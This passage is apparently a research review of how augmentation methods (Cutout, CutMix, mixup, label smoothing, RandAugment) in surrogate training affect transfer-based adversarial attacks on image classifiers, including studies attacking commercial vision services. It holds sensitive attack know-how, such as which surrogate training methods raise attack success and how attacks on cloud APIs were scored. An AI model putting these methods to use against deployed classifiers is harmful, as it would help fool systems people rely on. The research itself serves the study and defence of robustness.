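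The worst-case row corresponds to adversarial training. If $x$ is a local minimum of the loss, the largest increase within distance $\epsilon$ is about $\tfrac12\epsilon^2\sigma(H)$, so adversarial training directly penalises the largest eigenvalue. Away from a minimum, it also penalises the length of the gradient, because the worst shift can follow the slope. Random changes with mean zero have no such first-order effect. Zhang and colleagues found that adversarial training consistently lowered the eigenvalue. Most of the drop occurred at small perturbation budgets, while gradient similarity kept falling as the budget grew. They use this to explain "little robustness", the effect in which surrogates trained against slight perturbations transfer better than standard ones, while those trained against large perturbations transfer worse.

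Later results on adversarially trained surrogates are mixed. *Defense That Attacks* (2025) crafted perturbations on ImageNet surrogates at a budget of 16/255 and found that those from adversarially trained surrogates lowered the targets' accuracy more than those from other surrogates. *On the Trade-Off Between Transparency and Security in Adversarial Machine Learning* (2025) ranked 68 defended CIFAR-10 models by robustness and drew one at random from each tenth of the ranking. The correlation between a surrogate's robustness and its transfer ranged from −0.5 to 0.5, depending on the attack. With ten models, correlations of that size could easily arise by chance, but they rule out a strong and consistent benefit from robustness alone.

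Real augmentation policies resemble the brightness row much more than the worst-case row. A 224 × 224 colour image has 150,528 values, but small versions of RandAugment's operations, together with changes in the crop's position, size and shape, move it in a few dozen directions at most. The derivation therefore gives no reason to expect the largest eigenvalue to fall. Flattening the loss in some directions could still affect others, because the same weights process every image, but the second-order argument cannot show whether it does.

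On CIFAR-10, Zhang and colleagues found that mixup, CutMix and Cutout mostly made the surrogate less smooth. On ImageNette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet, the same methods had no consistent effect. Label smoothing, which doesn't change the images, made surrogates smoother on both datasets.

The expansion is also accurate only for small changes, and strong augmentation makes large ones. The rotation and colour change in the earlier dog example are much too large for a second-order approximation to be reliable. Strong augmentations also do not average out to the original image. The mean of many crops and rotations of a dog photograph is a blur, so *A Data-Augmentation Is Worth A Thousand Samples* expands around the mean image. For strong policies, the penalty then applies to curvature at this blurred mean, while the attacker starts from the clean photograph.

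### Distribution shift and gradient similarity

Augmentation can also change the gradient's direction. The penalty shrinks the entries of $Jv_i$, and the gradient's component along $v_i$ is a weighted sum of those entries. Suppose that standard training gives both surrogate and target the gradient (3, 4), where the first component is along brightness and the second along stripes, and that training with random brightness shifts changes the surrogate's gradient to (0.5, 4). The cosine similarity between the two models' gradients then falls from 1 to 0.87. But if the target was trained with the same shifts and also has the gradient (0.5, 4), the augmented surrogate's gradient matches the target's exactly, while the standard surrogate's has a cosine similarity of 0.87 with it. Whether augmentation raises or lowers gradient similarity therefore depends on how the target was trained.

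Suppose a target is trained on the ordinary data distribution $\mathcal{D}$. Zhang and colleagues hypothesize that a surrogate trained on an altered distribution $\mathcal{D}'$ will probably have lower average gradient similarity with the target than a surrogate trained on $\mathcal{D}$, if the two distributions are far enough apart. They reason that the directions that raise the loss should be more similar for two models trained on the same data. They also expect a surrogate trained on $\mathcal{D}$ to align better on average with unknown targets. They do not define "far enough", so a policy that left similarity unchanged would not refute the hypothesis.

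The table gives the average gradient similarities they measured on CIFAR-10 between ResNet-18 surrogates and VGG-16 targets.

| Surrogate's training | Standard target | Cutout target | CutMix target | Mixup target | Label-smoothing target |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.141 | 0.135 | 0.056 | 0.038 | 0.014 |
| Cutout | 0.103 | 0.140 | 0.055 | 0.042 | 0.013 |
| CutMix | 0.036 | 0.051 | 0.064 | 0.017 | 0.008 |
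| Mixup | 0.035 | 0.043 | 0.026 | 0.160 | 0.011 |
| Label smoothing | 0.047 | 0.037 | 0.023 | 0.025 | 0.022 |

Every augmented surrogate did worse than the standard surrogate against a standard target and better against a target trained with the same method, although the gain was large only for mixup. Both results are consistent with the hypothesis. Other parts of training also have an influence. Surrogates trained with sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM), which seeks weights whose neighbours also have low loss and leaves the images and labels unchanged, reached 0.196 against the standard target.

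Cutout lowered similarity with the standard target by 0.038, while the three methods that change labels lowered it by 0.094 to 0.106. One likely reason is that the probabilities a network learns to predict enter its gradient directly. With cross-entropy loss, the input gradient is

$$\nabla_x L=\sum_k (p_k-y_k)\,\nabla_x z_k,$$

where $z_k$ is the score of class $k$, $p_k$ its predicted probability, and $y_k$ is 1 for the true class and 0 for the others. On a picture of a cat, a standard network may give most of its remaining probability to "dog", so the gradient points from cat towards dog. Another standard network will often do the same. Label smoothing trains a network to spread the remaining probability evenly over all wrong classes, so its gradient points towards a mixture of them.

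This suggests that the information in the new labels is what matters. Dark Surrogate Model, a method reviewed by Wang and colleagues, aims to improve transfer by training a surrogate on a pretrained network's output instead of the dataset's labels, and it also uses CutMix. The pretrained network's probabilities reflect which classes resemble one another, and label smoothing removes that information.

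RandAugment, AutoAugment, cropping and colour jitter keep the labels, as Cutout does, so Cutout is the closest comparison in the table. This is one reason to expect these policies to lower gradient similarity less than mixup or CutMix do. Another is that most ImageNet classifiers are trained on random resized crops, so a surrogate trained the same way is closer to the target's distribution than one trained without them. Cutout's effect also depended on the set-up. On ImageNette, where Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned networks pretrained on ImageNet, Cutout surrogates were about as well aligned as the baseline. Fine-tuning may preserve most of the original gradients, so a surrogate trained from scratch with a strong policy could lose more alignment.

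However, RandAugment changes far more of each image than Cutout does. If the size of the shift matters, as the hypothesis proposes, RandAugment at high magnitude could lower similarity more, even without changing labels.

How a model is trained can affect its vulnerability to transferred attacks more than its architecture does. *Seeking Flat Minima over Diverse Surrogates for Improved Adversarial Transferability* (2025) removed groups of surrogates from an ensemble to see which targets became harder to attack. Removing the normally trained networks barely affected transfer to adversarially trained targets, and vice versa. Removing one family of architectures, however, usually reduced transfer to the other. Adversarial training is a much stronger intervention than RandAugment, so this result shows only how far a training method can separate models, not how far augmentation does.

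### Sensitivity to spatial frequencies

Researchers have also described augmentation's effect on a network in terms of spatial frequency. Low frequencies are gradual changes across an image, such as lighting and large shapes, and high frequencies are fine detail such as edges and texture. In *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision*, Yin, Gontijo Lopes and colleagues (2019) added a wave pattern of a single frequency and fixed size to test images and measured the error rate, repeating this for each frequency.

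On CIFAR-10, their standard network was highly sensitive to all but the lowest frequencies. Training with random pixel noise or with adversarial examples made networks much more robust at high frequencies and somewhat less robust at the lowest ones. The perturbations that fooled the standard network also consisted more of high frequencies, while those that fooled the adversarially trained network were concentrated at low ones. Noise augmentation had a similar effect on ImageNet. AutoAugment, by contrast, made the ImageNet network relatively robust to the widest range of low to middle frequencies.

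The second-order penalty may explain this. Changing brightness adds a uniform offset, which is the lowest frequency. Changing contrast or saturation rescales the patterns already in a natural photograph, which are mostly low-frequency. Colour operations, which make up most of AutoAugment's ImageNet list, therefore move images mainly in low-frequency directions, whereas independent pixel noise is spread evenly over all frequencies.

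Cropping should have a different effect, because random resized cropping presents the same texture at many frequencies during training. A crop that keeps 8% of the image is enlarged about 3.5 times when it is rescaled, so a fine texture appears at just over a quarter of its original frequency. Yin and colleagues used flips and crops in all their experiments, so their comparison cannot isolate the effect of cropping.

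Removing part of the image seems to do little for robustness at high frequencies. In the same kind of test on CIFAR-10, *AugMix* (2019) found that a network trained with Cutout was about as fragile at high frequencies as the baseline, whose error rate there exceeded 80%. Training with the AugMix method, which blends several augmented copies of an image, made the network much more robust at middle and high frequencies.

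An attacker follows the surrogate's input gradient, so the frequencies in that gradient matter more for transfer than error rates under wave patterns. Krishnamachari, Ng and Foo (2023) proved in *Fourier Sensitivity and Regularization of Computer Vision Models* that the Fourier transform of the input gradient equals the gradient with respect to the image's frequency components. They used this result to compute the share of the gradient's power in each frequency band. The shares depended on the dataset, training method and architecture, and standard ImageNet networks were sensitive to a wide range of frequencies. They trained all their CIFAR and SVHN models with random crops, flips, rotations and colour jitter, so the contribution of each augmentation is unknown.

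A difference in frequency sensitivity limits gradient similarity only loosely. The Fourier transform preserves angles, so the cosine between two gradients cannot exceed $\sum_k\sqrt{P_k^F P_k^G}$, where $P_k^F$ and $P_k^G$ are the shares of power that the surrogate's and target's gradients have in band $k$. If the surrogate has 80% of its power in low frequencies and 20% in high ones, and the target has the reverse, the cosine could still be as high as 0.8, far above the 0.141 that Zhang and colleagues measured between standard networks. The split would have to be about 99% to 1%, reversed in the target, for frequency mismatch alone to limit the cosine to 0.2. A shift in frequency sensitivity after augmentation is therefore weak evidence that transfer will change.

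Yin and colleagues found that frequency can be a poor guide even to ordinary robustness. When they trained a network on random noise with the same frequency profile as fog, it became more robust to low-frequency perturbations but worse on fog. Its accuracy under the heaviest fog fell from 74% to 46%.

### Does better generalisation give better transfer?

An attacker would have good reason to use strong augmentation if surrogates that generalise better also produced perturbations that transfer better. According to Zhang and colleagues, a 2022 paper by Yilin Wang and Farzan Farnia argues that they do. Wang and Farnia constrained the spectral norm of the surrogate's weight matrices (the most that a matrix can stretch a vector) and found that both generalisation and transfer improved.

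Zhang and colleagues accept the result but explain it differently. The product of the layers' spectral norms is an upper limit on the size of the network's input gradients, so the constraint also makes the surrogate smoother, and smoothness could account for the better transfer. If so, other ways of improving generalisation need not improve transfer, and one that lowers gradient similarity could reduce it.

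Their own surrogates support this. The table gives CIFAR-10 test accuracies for one random seed; transfer is the general result against four standard targets.

| Surrogate's training | Test accuracy | Transfer compared with standard |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 94.40% | |
| Mixup on 90% of batches or images | 96.13% | much worse |
| CutMix on 90% of batches or images | 95.93% | much worse |
| SAM | 95.20% | better |
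| Input gradient regularisation | 92.76% | mostly better |

Input gradient regularisation adds the length of the input gradient to the training loss. It gave the least accurate surrogate in the table, yet that surrogate transferred better than the standard one in most tests. The most accurate surrogate transferred badly. Across all the surrogates in the study, the correlation between clean accuracy and transfer success lay between −0.26 and 0.29 for every target and budget. These surrogates were all fairly accurate. One that misclassifies many clean images would presumably transfer worse, as the term $\gamma_F$ in the bound suggests. But raising accuracy from 94.40% to 96.13% improves that bound by only 1.7 percentage points, which a modest loss of gradient similarity easily outweighs.

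Zhang and colleagues also compare generalisation gaps (training accuracy minus test accuracy), but their ImageNette figures are hard to interpret. The strongest CutMix surrogate has 82% training accuracy and 98% test accuracy, a gap of −15 points. Test accuracy is the safer comparison, because training accuracy that low probably comes from scoring the network on mixed images, in which case the gap reflects how hard those images are.

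Experiments without augmentation also show that a surrogate's transfer can improve without a matching gain in accuracy. Gubri, Cordy and Le Traon (*Going Further*, 2023) trained ResNet-50 surrogates on CIFAR-10 for 150 epochs, dividing the learning rate by ten at epochs 50 and 100. Transfer peaked between epochs 51 and 55 for all nine targets and then declined. They then trained surrogates to have low loss over an unusually large neighbourhood of weights. This improved transfer by up to 47 percentage points over early stopping, while accuracy on ordinary test images stayed similar to that of standard training.

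These results complicate tests of strong augmentation. Augmented networks usually need more epochs to reach their best accuracy, as the AutoAugment experiments showed, and by then a standard surrogate may have passed its peak transfer rate. If both train for the same long schedule, augmentation could appear to help transfer only because it slows fitting to the training set. Stopping both early could instead favour the standard surrogate. Comparing the two at several epochs would show whether augmentation changes a surrogate's highest transfer rate or only the epoch at which it occurs.

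## Laboratory tests of augmentation applied one method at a time

Zhang and colleagues ran the most direct tests of how augmentation in a surrogate's training affects transfer. They trained surrogates that differed in one training method and compared how often perturbations from each fooled the same targets. The augmentations were Cutout, mixup, CutMix and label smoothing. The Cutout results are the most relevant to RandAugment, AutoAugment, cropping and colour jitter, because these methods also leave the labels unchanged.

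### The experiments and their baseline

Zhang and colleagues trained ResNet-18 surrogates from scratch for 200 epochs on CIFAR-10, and fine-tuned ResNet-50 networks pretrained on ImageNet for 50 epochs on ImageNette. They used five strengths of each augmentation and three random seeds for each setting. They crafted perturbations with PGD at budgets of 4/255, 8/255 and 16/255, and tested them on four target models per dataset, which had standard training unless stated otherwise.

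The strength of Cutout is the maximum side length of the blank square, which ranged from 8 to 24 pixels on CIFAR-10's 32-pixel images and from 80 to 160 pixels on ImageNette's 224-pixel images. The usual implementation centres the square on a random pixel and cuts off any part that falls outside the image. If Zhang and colleagues' code does the same, the square covers on average about 5% of a CIFAR-10 image at the weakest setting and 37% at the strongest, compared with 11% and 34% of an ImageNette image.

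Zhang and colleagues describe their baseline as standard training "without augmentations", and their appendix lists the batch size, learning rate and number of epochs but no random crops or flips. This suggests that the experiments compare Cutout with no augmentation at all. Comparing against surrogates trained with crops and flips would show what happens when an attacker adds a strong augmentation to an ordinary recipe, which is more useful for RandAugment.

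The baseline's CIFAR-10 test accuracy of 94.40% suggests that its training included padded crops and flips, since a ResNet-18 usually reaches about 95% with them and about 89% without any augmentation. "Without augmentations" therefore probably means without any of the four methods under test. According to Ecosyste.ms' *TransferAttackSurrogates*, a listing of the code that Zhang and colleagues released, a single script implements all their training methods, so the augmented surrogates probably had the same crops and flips as the baseline. On ImageNette, the surrogates started as ImageNet classifiers, and people usually train those on random resized crops.

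### What Cutout did to transfer

The table gives untargeted success rates in percent for CIFAR-10 at 8/255 and ImageNette at 16/255. Each figure is the average over three surrogates and includes the error bar that Zhang and colleagues report.

| Target | Standard surrogate | Weakest Cutout | Strongest Cutout |
|---|---|---|---|
| **CIFAR-10, 8/255** | | | |
| ResNet-50 | 79.9 ± 3.4 | 78.7 ± 2.4 | 63.9 ± 4.5 |
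| VGG-16 | 71.4 ± 3.5 | 71.9 ± 3.2 | 53.1 ± 3.6 |
| Inception-v3 | 80.1 ± 3.2 | 78.2 ± 0.9 | 64.1 ± 3.9 |
| DenseNet-121 | 93.0 ± 1.2 | 92.3 ± 0.9 | 80.4 ± 1.1 |
| **ImageNette, 16/255** | | | |
| VGG-16 | 61.7 ± 4.7 | 61.8 ± 1.4 | 56.4 ± 4.2 |
| DenseNet-121 | 81.4 ± 4.6 | 79.8 ± 2.4 | 75.0 ± 3.6 |
| MobileNetV2 | 49.3 ± 2.7 | 50.9 ± 1.9 | 46.3 ± 0.9 |
| Xception | 44.1 ± 5.1 | 43.8 ± 0.6 | 40.1 ± 2.1 |

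Weak Cutout made no clear difference to untargeted attacks. Across both datasets and all three budgets, transfer was slightly better than the baseline in 10 of 24 comparisons, slightly worse in 13 and the same in one. Strong Cutout reduced transfer in all 24. The reduction was large on CIFAR-10, where the error bars for strong Cutout and the baseline did not overlap for any target or budget. It was small on ImageNette, where the error bars overlapped in eight of twelve comparisons. The twelve comparisons for each dataset reuse the same three surrogates per setting, so their agreement is weaker evidence than twelve separate experiments.

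The strongest CutMix setting lowered attack success from 79.9% to 19.5% against ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10 and from 81.4% to 18.3% against DenseNet-121 on ImageNette.

Cutout's effect on CIFAR-10 also depended on the perturbation budget. Against ResNet-50, strong Cutout lowered the transfer success rate by 16.6 percentage points at 4/255, 16.0 at 8/255 and 8.1 at 16/255. The smaller drop at 16/255 is partly a ceiling effect, because the baseline already succeeded 92.8% of the time. Even at that budget, strong Cutout more than doubled the failure rate, from 7.2% to 15.3%.

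Targeted attacks lost more success than untargeted ones. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, targeted success against ResNet-50 was 39.4% from the standard surrogate, 35.8% from the weakest Cutout surrogate and 17.4% from the strongest. Even weak Cutout did worse than the baseline in all twelve targeted comparisons on this dataset, by 1.4 to 5.4 percentage points, and strong Cutout reduced targeted success by 43% to 59% relative to the baseline. An untargeted perturbation that is somewhat imprecise can still push the image into one of nine wrong classes, while a targeted one has to reach a particular class.

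Zhang and colleagues repeated the untargeted tests with AutoAttack, which combines several attacks, some of which don't use gradients. This time they also reported the middle strength. Against ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, success was 62.9% from the standard surrogate, and 62.4%, 55.5% and 49.5% from surrogates trained with increasing Cutout. The middle strength uses a 16-pixel square, the usual size for CIFAR-10, so Cutout at its normal strength seems to lower success by about seven points. The error bars at that strength were about as large as the difference, but success against the other three targets fell by 8 to 10 points. On ImageNette, success against DenseNet-121 at 16/255 changed little, from 83.3% with the baseline to 83.9%, 82.4% and 79.9% with increasing Cutout.

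In slides about the work, Zhang and colleagues call transfer from augmented surrogates "uniformly worse than the baseline". With Cutout, transfer is worse than the baseline only at the stronger settings.

### Why the effect was large on CIFAR-10 and small on ImageNette

On CIFAR-10, Cutout lowered gradient similarity and mostly made surrogates less smooth, but smoothness did not fall steadily as the square grew. According to Ecosyste.ms, Zhang and colleagues' code measures smoothness by the absolute value of the eigenvalue with the largest magnitude. For ReLU networks this is the same as the largest eigenvalue, because their loss almost never curves downwards. Label smoothing improved smoothness but worsened gradient similarity, and its success rates neither rose nor fell consistently as its strength increased.

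Cutout is meant to stop a network from relying on one distinctive detail, which may be why a Cutout network's gradients differ from a standard network's. Suppose a standard network recognises dogs mainly by the face, with an input gradient of 4 on the face and 1 on the body. Cutout sometimes hides the face, so a Cutout network may learn to use both equally, with a gradient of 3 on each. The cosine between the two gradients is then 0.86. On CIFAR-10, perturbations from Cutout networks transferred less well, although we might have expected attacking both face and body to fool more networks, since different networks rely on different details. Zhang and colleagues did not test this explanation of the gradient difference.

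Weak Cutout beat the baseline in a few cases, which they attribute to slightly better smoothness and a smaller loss of similarity. This fits poorly with their finding that Cutout mostly made CIFAR-10 surrogates less smooth. The gains were at most two points and the error bars overlapped, so chance is a simpler explanation.

On ImageNette, Cutout did not consistently change either property. Zhang and colleagues think fine-tuning explains the difference, because the pretrained networks had already learned ImageNette's classes and removing some pixels may not be enough to undo that learning.

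Two results support this explanation. The strongest squares cover about the same share of the image on both datasets, so a weaker augmentation cannot account for the smaller effect on ImageNette. A ceiling or floor in the success rates doesn't account for it either, because the effect is still smaller on ImageNette in tests where the baseline succeeded 42% to 44% of the time. In one such test on CIFAR-10 (VGG-16 at 4/255), strong Cutout reduced success from 42.3% to 26.9%. On ImageNette it reduced success from 42.7% to 34.5% against DenseNet-121 at 8/255, and from 44.1% to 40.1% against Xception at 16/255.

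Fine-tuning did not protect against CutMix, which hurt transfer about as much on ImageNette as on CIFAR-10. This also fits the explanation, because mixed labels can change the input gradient even if the ImageNet features stay much the same, whereas Cutout can affect it only through the features.

The comparison still does not isolate the effect of fine-tuning, because the two experiments also differ in dataset, image size, architecture, number of epochs and targets. Testing that effect would require training ResNet-50 surrogates on ImageNette both from scratch and from ImageNet weights, with the same Cutout settings.

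An attacker who downloads an ImageNet classifier and fine-tunes it with strong augmentation matches the ImageNette case, where changing only the images did little harm, while one who trains a surrogate from scratch with the same policy matches the CIFAR-10 case.

Adversarial examples from surrogates trained with the strongest Cutout setting transferred worse, even though that setting raised test accuracy from 94.40% to 95.79% on CIFAR-10 and from 96.74% to 96.97% on ImageNette.

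The CIFAR-10 surrogates trained with and without Cutout had all reached 100% training accuracy when Zhang and colleagues attacked them. The experiments therefore do not show whether Cutout lowers the best transfer rate a surrogate reaches earlier in training.

### Labels that no longer fit the image

Cutout can hide most of the object while the image keeps its original label. *Boosting the Adversarial Transferability of Surrogate Models with Dark Knowledge* (Yang, Xiao and Yu, 2022) reports evidence that this is part of the problem.

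Yang and colleagues trained surrogates with mixup, CutMix and Cutout, using a Cutout square 112 pixels wide. With the ordinary labels for each method, adversarial examples made on these surrogates transferred worse than those made on a surrogate trained without augmentation. They then kept the altered images but replaced the labels with the probabilities that a pretrained teacher network assigned to each image. If the square hides a dog's head, for example, the teacher might assign 60% to "dog", 15% to "sheep" and smaller amounts to other animals. With these labels, the same augmentations improved transfer.

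Yang and colleagues found that a ResNet-18 teacher was almost always nearly certain on ordinary CIFAR-10 training images, so its labels barely differed from the dataset's and added little information. When they applied CutMix to the images, the teacher was clearly less certain on about 40% of them. Augmentation therefore produced images on which the teacher's labels could give the surrogate new information.

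In tests of one strong attack on nine targets, the complete method, the Dark Surrogate Model, raised success rates compared with attacking the pretrained network directly. When the teacher had the same architecture as the surrogate, the gains reached 21.6% for ResNet-18 surrogates, 23.6% for DenseNet-121 and 11.0% for MobileNetV2. Imitation alone cannot explain these gains, because a surrogate that merely copied its teacher should transfer about as well as the teacher. With teachers of other architectures, the largest gains were 25.7%, 36.8% and 26.3%.

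Yang and colleagues believed they were the first to use ordinary data augmentation in a surrogate's training to improve transfer. Their results fit those of Zhang and colleagues, who used only the ordinary labels and found that augmentation mostly hurt transfer. RandAugment's distorted images might therefore harm transfer when paired with the dataset's labels but help it when paired with a teacher's. The case for testing this is reasonably good, since RandAugment can also make an image hard to recognise while its label stays fully certain. But the ordinary Cutout label is correct, unlike the half-and-half labels of mixup, so teacher labels may help less with policies that rarely hide the object.

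### When the target shares the augmentation

So far the targets had standard training. Most people who deploy a classifier train it with some augmentation, and an attacker might hope to gain by using the same one. Zhang and colleagues tested this on CIFAR-10 with ResNet-18 surrogates and VGG-16 targets. The table compares the success rates, in percent, of a standard surrogate and one trained the same way as the target. It includes adversarial training for comparison, with both target and surrogate trained against very small perturbations, of Euclidean length at most 0.01.

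| Target's training | Untargeted, standard surrogate | Untargeted, matched surrogate | Targeted, standard surrogate | Targeted, matched surrogate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cutout | 76.3 | 79.1 | 38.8 | 32.9 |
| CutMix | 79.5 | 54.6 | 42.4 | 14.2 |
| Mixup | 69.3 | 54.4 | 37.5 | 15.8 |
| Label smoothing | 72.3 | 46.7 | 34.6 | 11.9 |
| Adversarial training | 51.3 | 77.0 | 20.2 | 43.0 |

Training the surrogate with the same Cutout as the target raised the success rate of untargeted attacks by 2.8 points and lowered that of targeted attacks by 5.9 points. Zhang and colleagues give no error bars, perturbation budget or Cutout strength for this test. The success rates resemble those against standard targets at a budget of 8/255, where the error bars for VGG-16 were about 3.5 points, so the untargeted gain could easily be chance.

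When the target was trained with CutMix, mixup or label smoothing, training the surrogate the same way made attacks much less successful. Attacks from the standard surrogate fooled the mixup target more often than attacks from the mixup surrogate, even though the mixup surrogate's gradients were four times as similar to the target's as the standard surrogate's were. The mixup surrogates were less smooth, which may explain the result.

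Gradient similarity also predicts transfer poorly when we compare targets. A standard surrogate has a gradient similarity of 0.141 with a standard VGG-16 and only 0.014 with a VGG-16 trained with label smoothing. But at 8/255, its adversarial examples fooled the standard target 71.4% of the time and the label-smoothing target 72.3%. The strong correlations between similarity and transfer that Zhang and colleagues report come from comparing many surrogates on one target at a time, so they do not imply that a target with less similar gradients is harder to fool.

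Copying the target's training clearly helped the attacker only when that training was adversarial. The gain in untargeted attacks was 25.6 points for the target in the table and 47.1 points, from 22.5% to 69.6%, for a target trained against perturbations five times as large. Adversarial training changes a network far more than Cutout does, so these gains don't suggest that copying RandAugment would help an attacker as much.

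An attacker usually does not know the target's training recipe, so the effect of a wrong guess also matters. If the matched test used the strongest Cutout at 8/255, that surrogate did 18.3 points worse than the baseline against a standard VGG-16 and 2.8 points better against a Cutout target. The attacker would then need to be about 87% sure that the target used Cutout for copying it to help on average. If the test used the weakest Cutout, neither the gain nor the loss would be large enough to matter. For targeted attacks, copying Cutout did worse than the baseline even when the target used Cutout.

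Making the surrogate smoother was far more effective than guessing how the target was trained. Zhang and colleagues trained surrogates with a combination of SAM and Jacobian regularisation, which penalises how strongly a network's scores respond to changes in the pixels. These surrogates fooled the Cutout target 97.0% of the time in untargeted attacks and 80.2% in targeted ones, although their training used no information about the target's. They also did better than the matched surrogates against targets trained with CutMix, mixup or label smoothing. The only exception among these targets was the more strongly adversarially trained one, which the matched surrogate fooled 69.6% of the time and the SAM and Jacobian surrogate 47.1%.

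Zhang and colleagues also scored each surrogate by the number of target types for which its gradient similarity was higher than the baseline's, minus the number for which it was lower. Cutout's similarity was higher for two of the six types and lower for four, for a score of −2, while SAM's was higher for all six, for a score of +6. The score is a rough summary because it ignores the size of each difference. Cutout's two gains were only 0.005 and 0.004, while its largest losses were about 0.04.

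### Why Cutout is only a partial substitute for RandAugment

As of December 2026, no study appears to have varied RandAugment, AutoAugment, crop scale or colour jitter alone in a surrogate's training and then measured transfer. Several recent studies come close. Wang and colleagues' 2026 review describes methods for training or fine-tuning surrogates, including contrastive learning and alignment with a second model. One of these methods, the Dark Surrogate Model, uses a standard training augmentation, CutMix. *Defense That Attacks* compared 36 surrogates in December 2025, but it studied adversarial training. Yun and colleagues tested many augmentations, including colour changes, but applied them while crafting the perturbation rather than while training the surrogate. Zhang and colleagues' evidence on RandAugment comes from released vision transformers whose training recipe combined it with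 mixup and large-scale pretraining.

*One Model, Many Behaviors* (2026) compared classifiers with different training recipes, among them AutoAugment, AugMix and adversarial training, but it measured how well they detect images unlike their training data rather than how well attacks transfer from them. Crafting adversarial examples on those networks would be an easy first test of how the recipes affect transfer. It would not isolate the effect of augmentation, because the networks also trained for different numbers of epochs, with 270 for AutoAugment, 180 for AugMix and 90 for PixMix.

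Until someone runs the missing experiment, Cutout is the best available guide to these policies, and it is probably most useful for operations that remove content. The shifts in TensorFlow's RandAugment at its usual setting remove about as much of an image as the strongest Cutout does on average. This RandAugment also includes Cutout, with a square slightly smaller than the weakest one in the ImageNette tests, which had no measurable effect on untargeted transfer. Cutout within RandAugment is therefore unlikely to matter much.

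Colour changes alter every pixel and hide nothing, so Cutout gives little indication of their effect. Random resized cropping also changes the size of objects, which Cutout does not. Most ImageNet target models were trained on such crops, so an attacker testing crop scale would have to compare ordinary cropping with both lighter and heavier cropping.

Judging from the Cutout results, a strong policy that leaves labels unchanged will probably lower transfer from surrogates trained from scratch, and mild versions will probably change it little. But the drop could be anywhere from zero to more than the 16 points seen with strong Cutout against ResNet-50.

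These results apply to attackers with plenty of data. Zhang and colleagues trained their surrogates on whole training sets, and even the baseline was accurate. *Transfer Attacks Revisited* (2022), a study of attacks on commercial services, notes that attackers usually have much less data than the services do, and recommends augmentation to learn better features from limited data. If a surrogate is trained on only a few hundred photographs, strong augmentation might raise its accuracy by far more than the 1.4 points Cutout added on CIFAR-10. That gain could outweigh a loss of gradient similarity, but the experiments on these two datasets can't show whether it does.

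An experiment on RandAugment would also need more seeds if its effect were small. If the error bars in the CIFAR-10 tests are standard deviations, success rates seem to vary by about 3 points from one surrogate to the next. An 80% chance of detecting a 3-point difference would then require about 16 surrogates per setting. Three surrogates were enough to detect the effect of strong Cutout on CIFAR-10, but they would probably miss an effect the size of weak Cutout's.

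## Tests against commercial image-recognition services

In the laboratory tests, the researchers trained the target networks themselves. Commercial image-recognition services are more realistic targets but harder to study, because their owners do not publish the architecture or training data, and the services return several labels per image from a list much longer than any surrogate's. Two groups have attacked such services using surrogates trained with and without augmentation. One found that augmentation had almost no effect, and the other says its results contradict that finding.

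### Six augmentations, nine attacks and four services

The larger study, *Transfer Attacks Revisited* (Yuhao Mao and colleagues, 2022), targeted Google Cloud Vision, Amazon Rekognition, Alibaba Cloud and Baidu Cloud. For object classification, Mao and colleagues trained surrogates on ten ImageNet classes, using 80% of the roughly 500 photographs in each class. For gender classification, which Google's service does not offer, they used 10,000 photographs of people labelled male or female.

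Each task had 18 ResNet surrogates, covering three depths (18, 34 and 50 layers), training with or without ImageNet pretraining, and three kinds of training data: the raw photographs, the photographs plus adversarial examples, and augmented photographs. The augmentation consisted of six operations, each applied with probability 0.5:

- colour jitter, which changed brightness, contrast and saturation by up to 10%
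- an affine change, which rotated the image by up to 30° and shifted it by up to 10%
- a separate rotation of up to 30°
- a random change of perspective
- a horizontal flip
- a vertical flip

Only one image in 64 received none of the six changes. The geometric changes were strong, since three-quarters of the images were rotated at least once and half were turned upside down. The colour changes were much weaker than RandAugment's.

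Mao and colleagues attacked every surrogate with nine methods, including FGSM and PGD. None of the nine used momentum or attack-time transformations. The perturbation budget was 0.1 of the full pixel range, or about 25/255, which left faintly visible noise. Including 18 settings that used Inception and VGG surrogates, there were 180 settings in total. Each produced 200 adversarial images, or 36,000 per task.

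### How to score a service whose labels differ

A service may correctly label a photograph "sports" when the surrogate labels it "baseball". Mao and colleagues therefore sent the unaltered photographs to each service and picked out by hand the returned labels that fitted each class. The *Transfer Attacks Revisited* slides list "Baseball Glove", "Team Sport" and "Athlete" among the labels accepted for baseball, and "Motor", "Van" and "Car" among those for engine. They also ignored labels with confidence below 50% for Google and AWS, and below 10% for Alibaba and Baidu, which give many of their labels low scores.

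They then computed two rates. The misclassification rate is the share of adversarial images for which the service returns no accepted label for the true class. The matching rate is the share for which the service returns an accepted label for the wrong class that the surrogate chose.

Suppose the surrogate misclassifies a perturbed baseball photograph as an engine, and AWS returns "Team Sport" at 70%, "Car" at 62% and "Baseball" at 40%. The cut-off removes "Baseball", but "Team Sport" still fits the true class, so the image does not count as misclassified. It still counts as matched because "Car" is an accepted label for engine.

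If a hand-made list is too broad, the misclassification rate comes out too low and the matching rate too high. A list that is too narrow has the opposite effect. These errors matter less when comparing augmented surrogates with raw ones, because the same lists apply to both.

### What the regression found

Each combination of a ResNet surrogate, an attack and a service gives one success rate, and there are 648 combinations for object classification. Mao and colleagues used linear regression to model each rate as a sum of separate contributions from the service, the surrogate's training and the attack. The coefficient of augmentation estimates the effect of augmenting the training data. Because every combination occurs exactly once, this coefficient equals the average rate of the 216 combinations with augmented data minus that of the 216 with raw data.

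In the regression for misclassification, augmentation raised the success rate by 0.4 percentage points, with a standard error of 0.5 points, so the increase could easily be chance. FGSM raised the success rate by 7.3 points over the baseline attack, which adds one universal perturbation to every image. Differences between services explained 64.5% of the variation in success rates. Pretraining and the kind of training data explained another 1.1%, and the choice of attack another 24.3%.

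Mao and colleagues also estimated an interaction of −0.014 between augmentation and pretraining, meaning that augmentation's effect was 1.4 percentage points lower in pretrained surrogates than in those trained from scratch. Combined with the average effect of 0.4 points, this gives an effect of about +1.1 points from scratch and −0.3 with pretraining. The table gives the same calculation for all four measures, in percentage points.

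| Measure | Average success rate | Average effect of augmentation | Effect, trained from scratch | Effect, pretrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Objects, misclassified | 14.0 | +0.4 | +1.1 | −0.3 |
| Objects, matched | 6.6 | −0.6 | 0.0 | −1.2 |
| Gender, female labelled male | 6.0 | +0.8 | +0.3 | +1.3 |
| Gender, male labelled female | 6.7 | +1.0 | −0.4 | +2.4 |

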